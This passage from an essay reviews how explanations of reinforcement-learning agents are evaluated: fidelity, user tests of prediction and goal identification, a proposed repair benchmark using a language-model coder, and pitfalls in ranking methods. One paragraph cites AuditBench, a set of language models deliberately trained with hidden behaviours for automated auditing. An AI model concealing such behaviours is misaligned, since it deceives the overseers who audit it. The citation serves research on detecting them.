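Fidelity is therefore not a matter of opinion, and most measures of it do not depend on an audience. The Crafter benchmark is a partial exception, because a language model has to interpret each explanation before researchers can test it. But fidelity does depend on purpose. It also does not account for whether readers can understand the explanation, so an exact copy of a neural network agrees perfectly with the original but is just as hard to understand.

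The setting can determine some of the choices. In the United States, a lender who refuses a loan must state the "principal reasons", and under official guidance these must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and reports the factors that contribute most to the difference in score. The guidance gives other examples, such as comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or of those who only just passed. It does not require any single method, although different comparisons can produce different principal reasons.

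The insulin policy raises the same problem without any such guidance. A patient who asks why the dose was 8 units could get two different answers that are both true of the policy. The main reason may be a large meal if we compare the dose with the patient's previous one, or poor kidney function if we compare it with the average patient's.

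## Understanding measured by what a user can do

Both answers to the insulin patient are true of the policy, but the patient may be unable to use either. Some researchers therefore test the people who receive an explanation instead of the explanation itself, but they disagree on what to test. Rachum and colleagues point out that every way of evaluating explanations implies a definition of understanding.

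### Four tests of understanding

The table shows four such answers, with questions about the short-sighted agent on the grid.

| To understand an agent is to | Example of a test question | What the explanation must not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| feel that one understands it | How well do you understand this agent? | Nothing |
| predict its next action | Which way will it go from column 2? | The next action |
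| identify its goal | Which rewards did it learn to collect? | The goal |
| repair it | Can you make it earn more? | The fault |

The restrictions in the last column follow from an observation in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025). If an explanation states the agent's next action, users can copy the answer, so a prediction test can't show whether they understood anything. A counterfactual explanation usually gives away the answer if users must say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Choosing a test therefore excludes some methods from the comparison.

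Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure what people do with an explanation. For developers, they propose five measures:

- *Next action*: this is easy to check, but people may guess correctly, and one action out of a thousand explains little.
- *Overall goal*: the researcher needs several reward functions and an agent trained on each.
- *Sub-goal*, what the agent will pursue over the next few steps: this suits long episodes, but nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal.
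- *Changes to the situation* that would make the agent act differently: the smallest such change takes a lot of computation to verify.
- *Time taken*: this is easy to measure but very noisy.

For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest measuring the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way.

They call what they want to measure *actionability*, the ability of an explanation to "affect or change human behaviour". Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because the false story about the cautious agent would also change what a developer does. Most of their measures avoid this problem by checking whether people get something right.

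Gyevnar and Towers call measures of what a user can do objective, and reserve "subjective" for people's reports of their own confidence, understanding or preferences. Xiong and colleagues and *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead call an evaluation subjective if it depends on people at all, and objective only if it doesn't. A test of whether people can predict an agent's move is therefore objective under the first definition and subjective under the second. Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too much on people can reward persuasive explanations. This is a good reason to distrust ratings, but the concern applies less to tests with right and wrong answers.

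### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Researchers have used prediction to test explanations since at least 2018, when *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* examined whether saliency maps help people predict Pac-Man's next action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues gave the same people a prediction test and a description test, and the two tests favoured different explanations.

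The 124 participants, who had no training in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, one saw the bars of reward decomposition, one saw both and one saw neither. At each decision point, participants predicted the target before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new situation. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

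People who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The two explanations seemed to help people notice different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which predicted penalties for damaging its own side even when it attacked an enemy. It had sometimes attacked friends while exploring randomly in training, and its action values still reflected this. Only eight participants pointed out the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

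Seeing both explanations gave no such advantage in predicting the agent's actions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both tried to take everything into account, while people with neither could use a simple rule, such as that the agent attacks the enemy with the least health. At four other points, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At two points where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

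Seeing both the maps and the bars also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

A researcher using only the description test would have recommended showing both explanations, while one testing predictions only at the three difficult points would have recommended showing none. A weakness of the description test is that the researchers decided which concepts earned points, though they report that changing the smaller bonuses and deductions had little effect on the comparison. Users can score well on the prediction test with any rule that works often enough, even a wrong one such as Anna's nearest-treasure rule.

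### Which rewards the agent values

Two related experiments asked people about the agent's priorities instead of its moves. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane of a highway. Participants compared two rewards at a time and said which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged highway agents and 159 judged agents playing Ms. Pac-Man.

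Participants saw either the important moments that HIGHLIGHTS selects or random moments from the agent's runs. In both cases, the moments appeared either as short videos or as still images with reward bars.

The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, whether the moments were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy over random moments only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only when people saw no bars. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars was not significantly better overall than using the bars with random moments, but it may have helped people rank priorities whose rewards were similar. For a highway agent that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people ranked the priorities correctly 55% of the time with the combination and 44% with bars on random moments, though the margins of error overlap.

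Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well, since participants were asked which reward the agent valued and the bars show how much of each reward it expects. The match was even closer in Ms. Pac-Man, where the bars display the same action values that the researchers used, along with the agents' actions over several games, to establish the correct answers. They had to do this because the reward weights did not directly determine what those agents preferred. The study shows that people can read the bars, but not that the bars would help with a question whose answer they don't display.

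*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combines reward bars with a new method called COViz. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it continue for a few steps, and shows the result in the same video as what the agent actually did. The bars suggest why the agent chose an action, and the video shows what would have happened otherwise.

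In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation for three highway agents. In the second, 49 people saw a different type for each agent.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested | 5.40 |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

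The combination was significantly better than either method alone in both studies. Participants in the second study always saw it last, so practice could have helped, but practice can't explain the result in the first study, where nobody saw more than one type of explanation.

It is less clear how good 42% and 45% are. Amitai and colleagues call both results better than random, which would be false if participants had only two answers to choose from. Yet they use a coin toss as a benchmark when they discuss less informative scenes. Readers need to know how accurate random guessing would be to tell whether either explanation works on its own.

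The two experiments got different results from combining methods, perhaps because they combined different things. In the study by Septon and colleagues, HIGHLIGHTS only selected which moments to show, because the combined condition used still images. COViz added information about consequences that the bars don't contain. Anderson and colleagues also combined two kinds of information, and their participants described the agent better but were sometimes overwhelmed when they had to predict its behavior.

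### Identifying the agent's goal

An agent that learns to maximise reward over an entire episode may take many actions that make no sense individually. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, therefore asked people what the agent was working towards. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward function:

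- *Eat dots*: +1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: +1 for each energy pill and each ghost eaten.
- *Survive*: +0.5 for every time step without losing a life.
- *Lose a life*: −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. The researchers included it because developers also have to recognise irrational behaviour.

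One hundred people recruited online each saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind, giving 400 answers per method. Every question showed a game situation and an explanation of the agent's decision, and participants had to choose the agent's goal from a list. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Method | What participants saw | Correct goals | Rated understanding out of 5 |
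|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Towers and colleagues count only the video method as better than chance because they require a method to beat chance for every goal. Participants shown the reward forecast gave the right answer 34.9% of the time over 400 answers, which is clearly more than guessing would normally produce. But the forecast convincingly beat chance only for "lose a life", where participants were right 50.5% of the time. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could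 recognise it from the minus signs without understanding anything else in the chart.

A minus sign is still useful, since it might help a developer find a serious mistake in the reward function. But whether one appears depends on how the researchers wrote the reward. They could have produced a similar agent by giving it a reward of +1 for dying, and the forecast would then have contained no minus sign.

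The result for the sentence about the next action also depended on one goal. Participants who saw it were right on 46.5% of the "survive" questions, but on an average of only about 23% for the other goals. They chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, perhaps because they found that goal plausible. Choosing it that often without looking at the sentence would be right on 36% of the "survive" questions, so much of the apparent success could come from a habit of guessing "survive".

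The saliency map was the only method for which the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, most votes for the agent whose goal was to lose a life went to "eat dots". Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the parts of the screen that influenced the network were those that would matter to a person with the same goal.

The video method was clearly the most successful. With the videos, 44 of the 100 participants identified at least three of the four goals, compared with between five and nine for each of the other methods and about five expected from guessing. Accuracy with the videos still ranged from 69.3% for energy pills and ghosts to 40.5% for dots, because participants often confused those two goals.

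The study had no condition without an explanation. The closest was the sentence about the next action, which Gyevnar and Towers had proposed as a possible baseline. Compared with that sentence, the video scored about 24 percentage points higher, the reward forecast six points higher, and the saliency map six points lower. The study also didn't include an ordinary video of the agent playing, so we can't tell whether participants benefited from seeing a *similar* situation or simply from watching the agent.

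Towers helped develop the two methods that came first and second, which is a reason for others to repeat the study. The researchers published their data and listed several weaknesses. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, there were only four questions per method, and there were no attention checks after the introduction. The agents also sometimes pursued their own goals badly.

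### Feeling sure and being right

Participants in the same study rated how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, how easy the goal was to identify, and how confident they were. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and ratings of understanding or ease. The sentence about the next action had almost the same average rating for understanding as the videos. The reward forecast had the lowest, although it ranked second in accuracy.

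Participants also rated their confidence after each answer. With the videos, answers marked "very confident" were right 60% of the time, compared with 31% for those marked "unconfident". With the saliency maps, confidence did not indicate whether an answer was right. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and 24% of those 188 were right.

In the other experiments, too, the explanations that made people more accurate did not satisfy them more. In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, the summary without further explanation had the highest satisfaction score and the lowest accuracy, although none of the differences in satisfaction was significant. In their second study, participants answered most accurately with the combination, but 53% ranked it last and one called it "too confusing". Septon and colleagues found that reward bars improved accuracy compared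 with videos but did not raise confidence or satisfaction.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar gap for teams of agents. Its 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with a new kind of summary than with an older one, but they showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings, possibly because the older one looked like a familiar flowchart.

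An explanation can help users on one test and not on another, even when both tests have right answers. In *GANterfactual-RL*, counterfactual pictures helped people work out which strategies the agents pursued, but did not help them choose a suitable agent for a given task. People were also not satisfied with the pictures.

Two studies of a different kind of agent that teaches people an unfamiliar subject included *placebic* explanations, which look like real ones but contain nothing useful. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found no significant difference in satisfaction between these and explanations that people could act on. This does not prove that people were equally satisfied with both, and the study also had trouble showing the expected differences from a group given no explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test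 results, and that tests identified the useful explanations better than ratings did.

Misplaced confidence may arise partly because people don't notice when an explanation fails to answer their question. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that assessed requests for a higher credit limit. When an explanation lacked the information participants wanted, they often made assumptions about how it worked and used those to infer an answer. For example, some judged an input's importance from a curve that shows how the prediction changes with that input.

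Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct this. In a later experiment with 316 people, participants became better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a chatbot pointed out what an explanation could not support and then offered a more suitable one. The research did not involve reinforcement learning, but it is consistent with the result for saliency maps. A map of what influences the next action gives no direct information about a goal, yet nearly half the answers based on one were confident.

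Researchers still have reason to ask for ratings. Gyevnar and Towers defend them as a supplement to tests, because people's opinions may determine whether they adopt a method at all. An explanation that doubles users' accuracy is of little use if most people choose not to use it. Ratings of confidence also reveal harmful explanations that a test alone would miss. If people answer 25% of questions correctly with either of two methods, but one leaves them unsure and the other leaves them certain, the second is more dangerous.

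### Repairing a broken agent

Developers often want an explanation because an agent is not working, and some researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice the problem. According to Rachum and colleagues, Olson and colleagues hid the ship's position from a Space Invaders agent, and the share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactual states. But noticing a flaw is easier than repairing it, and no study has compared several explanation methods on the same set of repairs.

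Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark called EvalXRL to do this. Their answer to the question of what understanding means is that someone who understands a mechanism can fix it when it breaks. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers break an agent by changing its training code or its environment.
2. A language model that writes and runs code, the *coder*, receives the agent, the source code and one explanation method with its documentation.
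3. The coder looks for the fault. It may use the method repeatedly, run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent.
4. A sealed copy of the original environment measures how well the repaired agent performs.

The coder has no internet access and can't alter the scoring. It doesn't have to say what was wrong. The planned environments are the treasure grid, a data centre's cooling system and a network of traffic lights. Besides the short-sighted agent, the faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a cooling agent trained on summer weather that has to work in winter.

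If P stands for performance, the repair score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

where the clean agent is one without the fault. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 1 point and the clean one 9. If the coder uses an explanation method and the repaired agent earns 7, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

The coder may have managed much of this without the explanation, so the benchmark repeats every repair without one as a baseline. If the agent earns 5 after that repair, the baseline score is 4/8, or 0.5. The *lift*, the part of the score attributed to the method, is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

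A method could also mislead the coder so badly that the agent earns −1. The formula then gives −0.25, but the main score would be 0, the same as for no change. Rachum and colleagues therefore also report the value without the limits.

They plan at least six repairs for each combination of method and fault, and will set the final number after a pilot. Six may be too few. If individual repair scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the lift would be about 0.17. A measured lift of 0.25 would be compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a lift of nearly 0.6.

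The lift also depends on how hard the fault is to find without help. A coder that reads the source code may notice the discount factor of 0.3 immediately and repair the agent perfectly. No method could then have a lift above 0, however well it explained the agent.

### What the benchmark is expected to show

The proposal contains a design and three hypotheses but no results. It leaves the pilot to a follow-up paper, which appears not to have been published as of early October 2026.

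They expect different methods to help with different faults. If they are right, researchers could not rank the methods on a single scale. Showing this would require a reversal, where one method has the larger lift on one fault and the smaller lift on another. If method A had lifts of 0.6 and 0.2 on two faults and method B had 0.3 and 0.1, the size of A's advantage would vary, but A would still rank first on both.

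They also expect that even a coder given a plain description of the fault will not always repair the agent completely. This condition, the *cheat oracle*, shows how much of the difficulty lies in repairing the agent rather than diagnosing the fault. A good explanation might contain useful repair details that the description lacks, so the condition is not a strict upper limit.

Their most surprising hypothesis is that at least one method will make the coder significantly worse at repairing at least one fault. They expect this when an explanation accurately describes a symptom unrelated to the cause. For the short-sighted agent, a saliency map might correctly show that the network ignores both treasures. A coder could conclude that the agent can't see them and start rewriting its inputs, which are not the problem.

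Research on auditing language models gives some support to this worry. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours, and an automated investigator that tries to discover them. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the investigator, which performed best with tools that only prompt the model and read its replies. Rachum and colleagues cite two similar findings. In ALMANACS, no explanation method beat the baseline without explanations, and in Pando, most methods that look inside a model did no better than prompting it with the same budget.

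### What a repair leaves open

A coder can also repair an agent for the wrong reason. Suppose the coder sees the reward bars for the short-sighted agent, in which the large treasure counts for only 0.024, and concludes that the treasure's reward is too small. It raises the reward from 10 to 500 and retrains the agent with the same discount factor of 0.3. The agent now always goes for the large treasure and gets a perfect repair score, because no cell on the grid requires a detour of more than five steps, and 500 × 0.3⁵ is about 1.2, which is more than the small treasure's 1. On a grid one column wider, the agent would repeat its old mistake in the first column, because 500 × 0.3⁶ is only about 0.36.

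Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method might raise the score by "short-circuiting understanding rather than building it". They add that repair is only one purpose of explanations, and that a method that doesn't help with repair may still help people trust an agent appropriately or hold its makers accountable.

They list several other limits:

- The score belongs to a method together with its documentation, so better examples could raise it without any change to the method.
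- The researchers designed the faults themselves, and faults in deployed systems may be different.
- The coder has full access to the code and the network, which users of a commercial agent would not have.
- The language model may remember typical faults from its training data.

The baseline helps identify faults that the coder remembers, because the coder will also repair those without an explanation. The researchers also plan to use language models from several families and new combinations of faults.

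The hardest limitation to remove is that the coder is a language model rather than a person. The proposal suggests comparing the coder's results with interviews of about 12 people who know software engineering. Until that is done, it would use the benchmark only as a filter, assuming that a method which fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a human developer. That assumption is doubtful for visual explanations. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, the most successful explanation was a video, and a coder that works mainly with text and numbers might get little from it.

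## Comparability: what can be concluded from ranking methods

Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, only 55 compare their explanations with those of other researchers. (The number that tested their method on users is also 55, but that is a separate count.) He points out that the field has no unified way of comparing methods. He wants developers to be able to find out which method of a given type works best for a given target, such as a single action. He therefore asks for a common assessment, more measures for each type of method, more user studies, and a good user interface for every method.

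Researchers also seldom measure the same things. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, by Qing and colleagues, lists how each work evaluated its method. All 31 works that explain agents through their states report the reward the agent earned, and all but one discuss examples. But only five tested whether users could predict what the agent would do, only three measured fidelity, and none did both. For the 11 works on explaining rewards, the survey lists only the agent's reward and examples. Anyone comparing two of these methods from the published results could usually compare only the agents' rewards, which don't show whether anybody understood the agents.

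### Methods that answer different questions

Bekkemoen links explanation methods to the questions people ask about agents, such as how to get an agent to do a particular thing. Two methods may answer different questions about the same decision. For example, Milani and colleagues describe explanations that compare actions by their chance of success, such as 85% for the action the agent chose and 38% for another. These percentages can show a user why the choice was sensible, and a saliency map can show which part of the screen it depended on, but neither can show both.

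Some methods answer several questions. Saulières describes a graph of an agent's policy that shows users what the agent will do in a certain kind of state, when it takes a certain action, and why it did not take that action in a particular state. Testing only whether users can predict the agent would miss much of what the graph is for.

Comparing only methods of the same kind might avoid this problem, but the surveys disagree about what the kinds are:

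- Milani and colleagues ask whether a method explains the immediate context of an action, the influence of training or of the Markov decision process (MDP), or long-term behaviour.
- Glanois and colleagues separate policies that people can read from explanations that someone adds to an unreadable policy.
- Qing and colleagues ask which component a method explains: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task.
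- Saulières first asks whether a method explains a policy, a sequence of actions or a single action, and then how it does so.

The table shows where four of the methods from the first section belong.

| Method | Milani and colleagues | Glanois and colleagues | Qing and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER's tree | Feature importance | Interpretable decision-making | Agent model | Policy (interpretable policy) |
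| Saliency map | Feature importance | Explainability | State | Action (feature importance) |
| Reward decomposition | Learning process and MDP | Explainability | Reward | Action (expected outcomes) |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Policy level | Explainability | State | Policy (summary) |

Two columns needed some interpretation. The three entries for explainability follow from Glanois and colleagues' definitions, though reward decomposition is a borderline case because it begins before training. HIGHLIGHTS is under "State" because that is where Qing and colleagues put a similar method, which selects interesting moments from an agent's history and shows them as video.

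Milani and colleagues' scheme groups VIPER with saliency maps, Saulières's groups it with HIGHLIGHTS, and the other two schemes put it in a group of its own. Of the six possible pairs among the four methods, five share a group in at least one scheme, but none does in more than two. A claim that a method beats "comparable" ones can therefore depend on which survey the researcher used to choose them.

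The schemes are open to dispute. Qing and colleagues complain that Milani and colleagues' categories overlap. They cite Verma and colleagues' programs, which are listed under feature importance but also explain the agent's long-term goals. Saulières's scheme has the opposite problem if researchers follow his advice to compare methods with the same target and type, because no two of the four methods could then be compared. This rule would also have excluded Anderson and colleagues' comparison of saliency maps with reward bars.

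### Three methods and three tests

Suppose a researcher tests three explanation methods on the same agent and scores them from 0 to 1 for how well users predict the agent, how well they repair it and how satisfied they are. These scores are invented:

| Method | Prediction | Repair | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

C has the lowest score on every test, so A and B both *dominate* it. C therefore comes last under any positive weights, and people can reject it without agreeing on the weights.

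Choosing between A and B does require weights. If P is the weight of prediction and R the weight of repair, the difference between their weighted totals is

total of A − total of B = 0.5P − 0.6R.

Satisfaction does not affect the ranking because A and B have the same score for it. A therefore wins only if prediction weighs more than 1.2 times as much as repair. With equal weights, B wins by 1.7 to 1.6. A hospital whose doctors need to anticipate doses might count prediction twice, and A would win by 2.5 to 2.1. A software company might count repair twice, and B would win by 2.5 to 1.8. Both organisations can accept every score in the table and still rank the methods differently.

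A change of scale can reverse the ranking even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the prediction test offers four possible moves, so guessing scores 0.25. The researcher might reasonably correct for this by subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.75, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction still scores 1. A's prediction score becomes about 0.87 and B's becomes 0.2. With equal weights, A now wins by about 1.57 to 1.5, although the users' answers are the same. Dividing by 0.75 has the same effect as increasing the weight of prediction by a third.

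Researchers also commonly rescale each test's scores so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. B then beats A by about 2.17 to 2.14. But suppose a researcher adds a poor method D, which scores 0.3, 0 and 0.4. D widens the range of repair scores, so A's 0.2 rescales to a higher value, and A now beats B by 2.25 to 2.17. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other methods the researcher includes, and the surveys disagree about which methods belong in the comparison.

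A weighted total also lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. But a developer who has to repair the agent may reject any method that scores below 0.5 on repair, and A's excellent prediction score would not change that.

Even dominance is only as certain as the measurements. If each repair score is the share of users who succeeded, and 50 people used each method, A's lead over C is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. C could actually be better than A for repair, and a developer who cared mostly about repair would then be wrong to choose A.

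### Whether a test measures what it is supposed to

These calculations assume that the tests measure what their names suggest, a property psychologists call *construct validity*. Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from people's answers and need evidence that the inference is sound. Researchers who study explanations face the same problem when they measure understanding. Milani and colleagues, for instance, consider it invaluable to assess how relevant an explanation is to its audience and how much mental effort it takes, but concede that both are hard to measure.

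One way to check tests is to compare them, since two tests of the same thing should give similar results. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Towers and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy in identifying the agent's goal, so at least one of the two measured understanding of the goal poorly.

Agreement between similar questions is weaker evidence. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Gombolay and colleagues, 2019) asked people to rate statements from 1 to 7, including "I understand the behavior represented within the model" and "I like the level of readability of this model". People who like a tidy diagram may agree with both statements and still mispredict what the agent will do, so matching answers show only that people's impressions are consistent.

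A test can also have a misleading name. In Qian and colleagues' "trust calibration task", participants watched paired clips of agents that followed either the original policy or an interpretable one, and rated how much they trusted each agent's decisions. Calibrated trust normally means trust that matches an agent's reliability. If an agent makes safe decisions 60% of the time, a user who expects 60% is better calibrated than one who expects 90%, but the second would probably give a higher rating. The clips also show how well the agent plays rather than how readable its policy is, so an unreadable policy that plays well could score very well.

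Sometimes the problem is the metric's formula. Qing and colleagues describe a "hit rate" for users' predictions that averages the squared difference between the predicted action and the real one. Despite its name, this measures error, so lower values are better. For moves on a grid, the result also depends on how the programmer numbers them. Suppose up = 1, down = 2, left = 3 and right = 4. A user who twice predicts "left" when the agent goes right has a total squared error of 2, while a user who makes only one mistake, predicting "up" when the agent goes right, has a total of 9. If the programmer swaps the numbers for "up" and "left", the totals become 18 and 1.

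Tests without people raise the same question. Saulières describes an experiment in which Wäldchen and colleagues used Connect Four, a game where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. An agent sees only the cells that an explanation method has marked as important, and the researchers measure how often it wins. This is a good way to test whether the marked cells contain enough information to play well, but it does not directly show whether the agent being explained relied on them, because a method could raise the win rate by marking cells that agent had ignored.

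### Packaging, medium and environment

Even a valid test can rank methods wrongly if there is a *confound*, meaning some other difference between the methods that affects the result. One example is packaging, which includes layout, wording and instructions. To compare decision trees with neural networks, Silva and colleagues redrew a network as a decision-making aid that people could follow. Participants received a "one-hot" version of the network. When the researchers drew the true CartPole network in the same way, the result was "exceptionally complicated", although the network had no hidden layer. The participants' version therefore probably made the network look easier than it was. A better or worse drawing could also have changed the study's result without any change to the network.

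Saulières mentions a method that presents decision trees as flowcharts, with each test worded as a question in ordinary language. If people did better with this than with one of VIPER's trees, the wording alone might explain the difference, so the researcher should give VIPER's tree the same wording before drawing a conclusion. Two of Saulières's requests therefore conflict. A dedicated interface would make each method more useful, but it would also make methods harder to compare, because it would be harder to tell whether the method or its interface helped.

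The medium can have a similar effect. Suppose people identify an agent's goal 40% of the time from a text about the rewards it expects, and 60% of the time from a video of a similar situation. The researcher can't conclude from this that similar situations are much more informative than rewards, because the medium also differs. People might score 55% with a video about rewards and 45% with a text about a similar situation. Changing from text to video would then account for 15 of the 20 percentage points, and changing the content for only 5. The researcher needs to test all four combinations to find out.

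Saulières describes a study by Pierson and colleagues that separates some of these effects. Users received either HIGHLIGHTS summaries or graphs of the agent's behaviour, with or without saliency maps, so the researchers could see whether adding saliency maps helped with each type of summary.

A ranking also depends on the environment. Saulières notes that saliency maps work only for agents that observe images, so a benchmark without images excludes them. Other methods can be used in any environment but suit some better than others. Milani and colleagues point out that ordinary decision trees can divide states only along lines parallel to the axes, because they test one input at a time. This suits the short-sighted agent in the original grid, where testing whether the column is 2 or lower is enough to determine which treasure it will take.

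Now suppose the large treasure is in the top right corner instead of the bottom right. The agent still takes the small treasure whenever the large one is at least two steps farther away. This now applies to cells whose column and row numbers add up to 6 or less, so the border between the two groups of cells is diagonal. A tree that tests only columns and rows has to approximate this border with a staircase, which takes ten tests instead of one. The one-line program that compares distances does not change. A researcher who counted tests could therefore call the two formats equally simple or the program ten times simpler, depending on where the large treasure is.

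### One definition for the whole field

One response to all this is to require everyone to use the same definition and measure. In their workshop proposal, Kohler and colleagues call the lack of definitions and a common paradigm the biggest challenge in research on interpretable reinforcement learning. The best argument for a standard is that it would let people compare methods that nobody has tested side by side. Testing every pair among 238 methods would take 28,203 comparisons. With a standard test, 238 evaluations would be enough, and each new method would need only one more.

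A standard precise enough to settle disputes may not apply to every method. For example, Saulières cites ten axioms by Amgoud and Ben-Naim for judging explanations, one of which requires an explanation to contain only useful features. The axioms apply only to explanations that consist of some of the model's inputs, so they could help researchers compare methods that list important inputs, but not methods that produce video summaries or programs.

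The more serious problem with an official measure is that researchers would begin to optimise it instead of interpretability itself. They already train agents on such proxies. Glanois and colleagues describe a method that penalises a neural network during training if a small decision tree cannot approximate its decisions well. This may be a good way to obtain simpler networks, but if the size of that tree were also the official measure of interpretability, the training would improve the score directly, whether or not anyone understood the network better.

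A parameter count would have a similar weakness. Saulières reports that one kind of surrogate tree needs 1.1% as many parameters as the network it imitates, so it would score about 90 times better on this measure. But the tree's tests use weighted sums of inputs, so it may not be 90 times easier to read.

On the grid, a researcher could cheat by adding the network's chosen move to the tree's inputs. With three tests, the tree could identify which of the four moves the network chose and match it in every cell, wherever the treasures were. The tree would be tiny and have perfect fidelity, but it would explain nothing. Glanois and colleagues would not call it decomposable, because they also require intelligible inputs. A standard could add that requirement, but someone would then have to judge which inputs are intelligible, and for whom.

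A standard measure is therefore safest as a filter. Researchers can use it to reject a decision tree with a million leaves before paying for a user study. If they also use it to choose among the better methods, they need to keep checking that improvements in the measure still help people.

### A profile of scores

A researcher can instead report every score separately, as in the table for A, B and C. Readers can then see which methods dominate others and apply their own weights to the rest. Glanois and colleagues use such a profile for the parts of a system. They see little point in asking whether a whole reinforcement learning system is simulatable, and would rather say, for instance, that it has uninterpretable inputs but a simulatable reward model and policy. An overall rating could hide the uninterpretable inputs.

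But a profile can still mislead if the tests leave out what a method is for. Qing and colleagues rate four types of method as high or low on five properties:

| Type of method | Gives quantities | Gives detail | Easy to verify | Clear | Requires knowledge of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the agent's model | High | High | High | Low | High |
| Explains rewards | High | High | Low | High | High |
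| Explains states | High | High | Low | High | Low |
| Explains tasks | Low | Low | High | High | Low |

Qing and colleagues suggest explaining states to people who want to make better short-term decisions, and explaining rewards to people who want to perform better in the long term. None of the five properties reflects this difference. Judged on those properties alone, nobody would have a reason to explain rewards, because methods that explain states match those that explain rewards on the first four and require less knowledge. Dominance is therefore a reason to reject a method only if the tests cover everything the user needs from it.

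Adding more tests makes such omissions less likely, but it also makes dominance rarer. If two methods were equally likely to win each test and the tests were independent, one of them would win all three tests a quarter of the time. With ten tests, this would happen in one of every 512 comparisons. A long profile may therefore leave almost all methods unranked. More researchers can also advertise a win, since A's developers can truthfully claim the best prediction score and B's the best repair score. These claims are misleading if each group publishes only the column its method wins instead of the whole table.

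### One audience, one question and one task

The narrowest approach is to compare methods only after specifying who will use them, what those users want to know and what they have to do. For example, a researcher could give each developer of the insulin policy one of three explanations and the same amount of time to find out why some doses lead to dangerously low blood sugar. If significantly more developers succeeded with the reward bars than with the tree, the researcher could recommend the bars for this job without first settling on a definition of interpretability.

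Unlike Saulières's advice, this policy holds the question constant instead of the type of method. Developers choosing an explanation often need to compare different types, which his rule would not allow. When a type includes many methods, it makes sense to compare those first and include only the best in the wider comparison. Some things to be explained have few candidate methods, though. Saulières counted 176 works that explain policies and 90 that explain single actions, but only 13 that explain sequences of actions.

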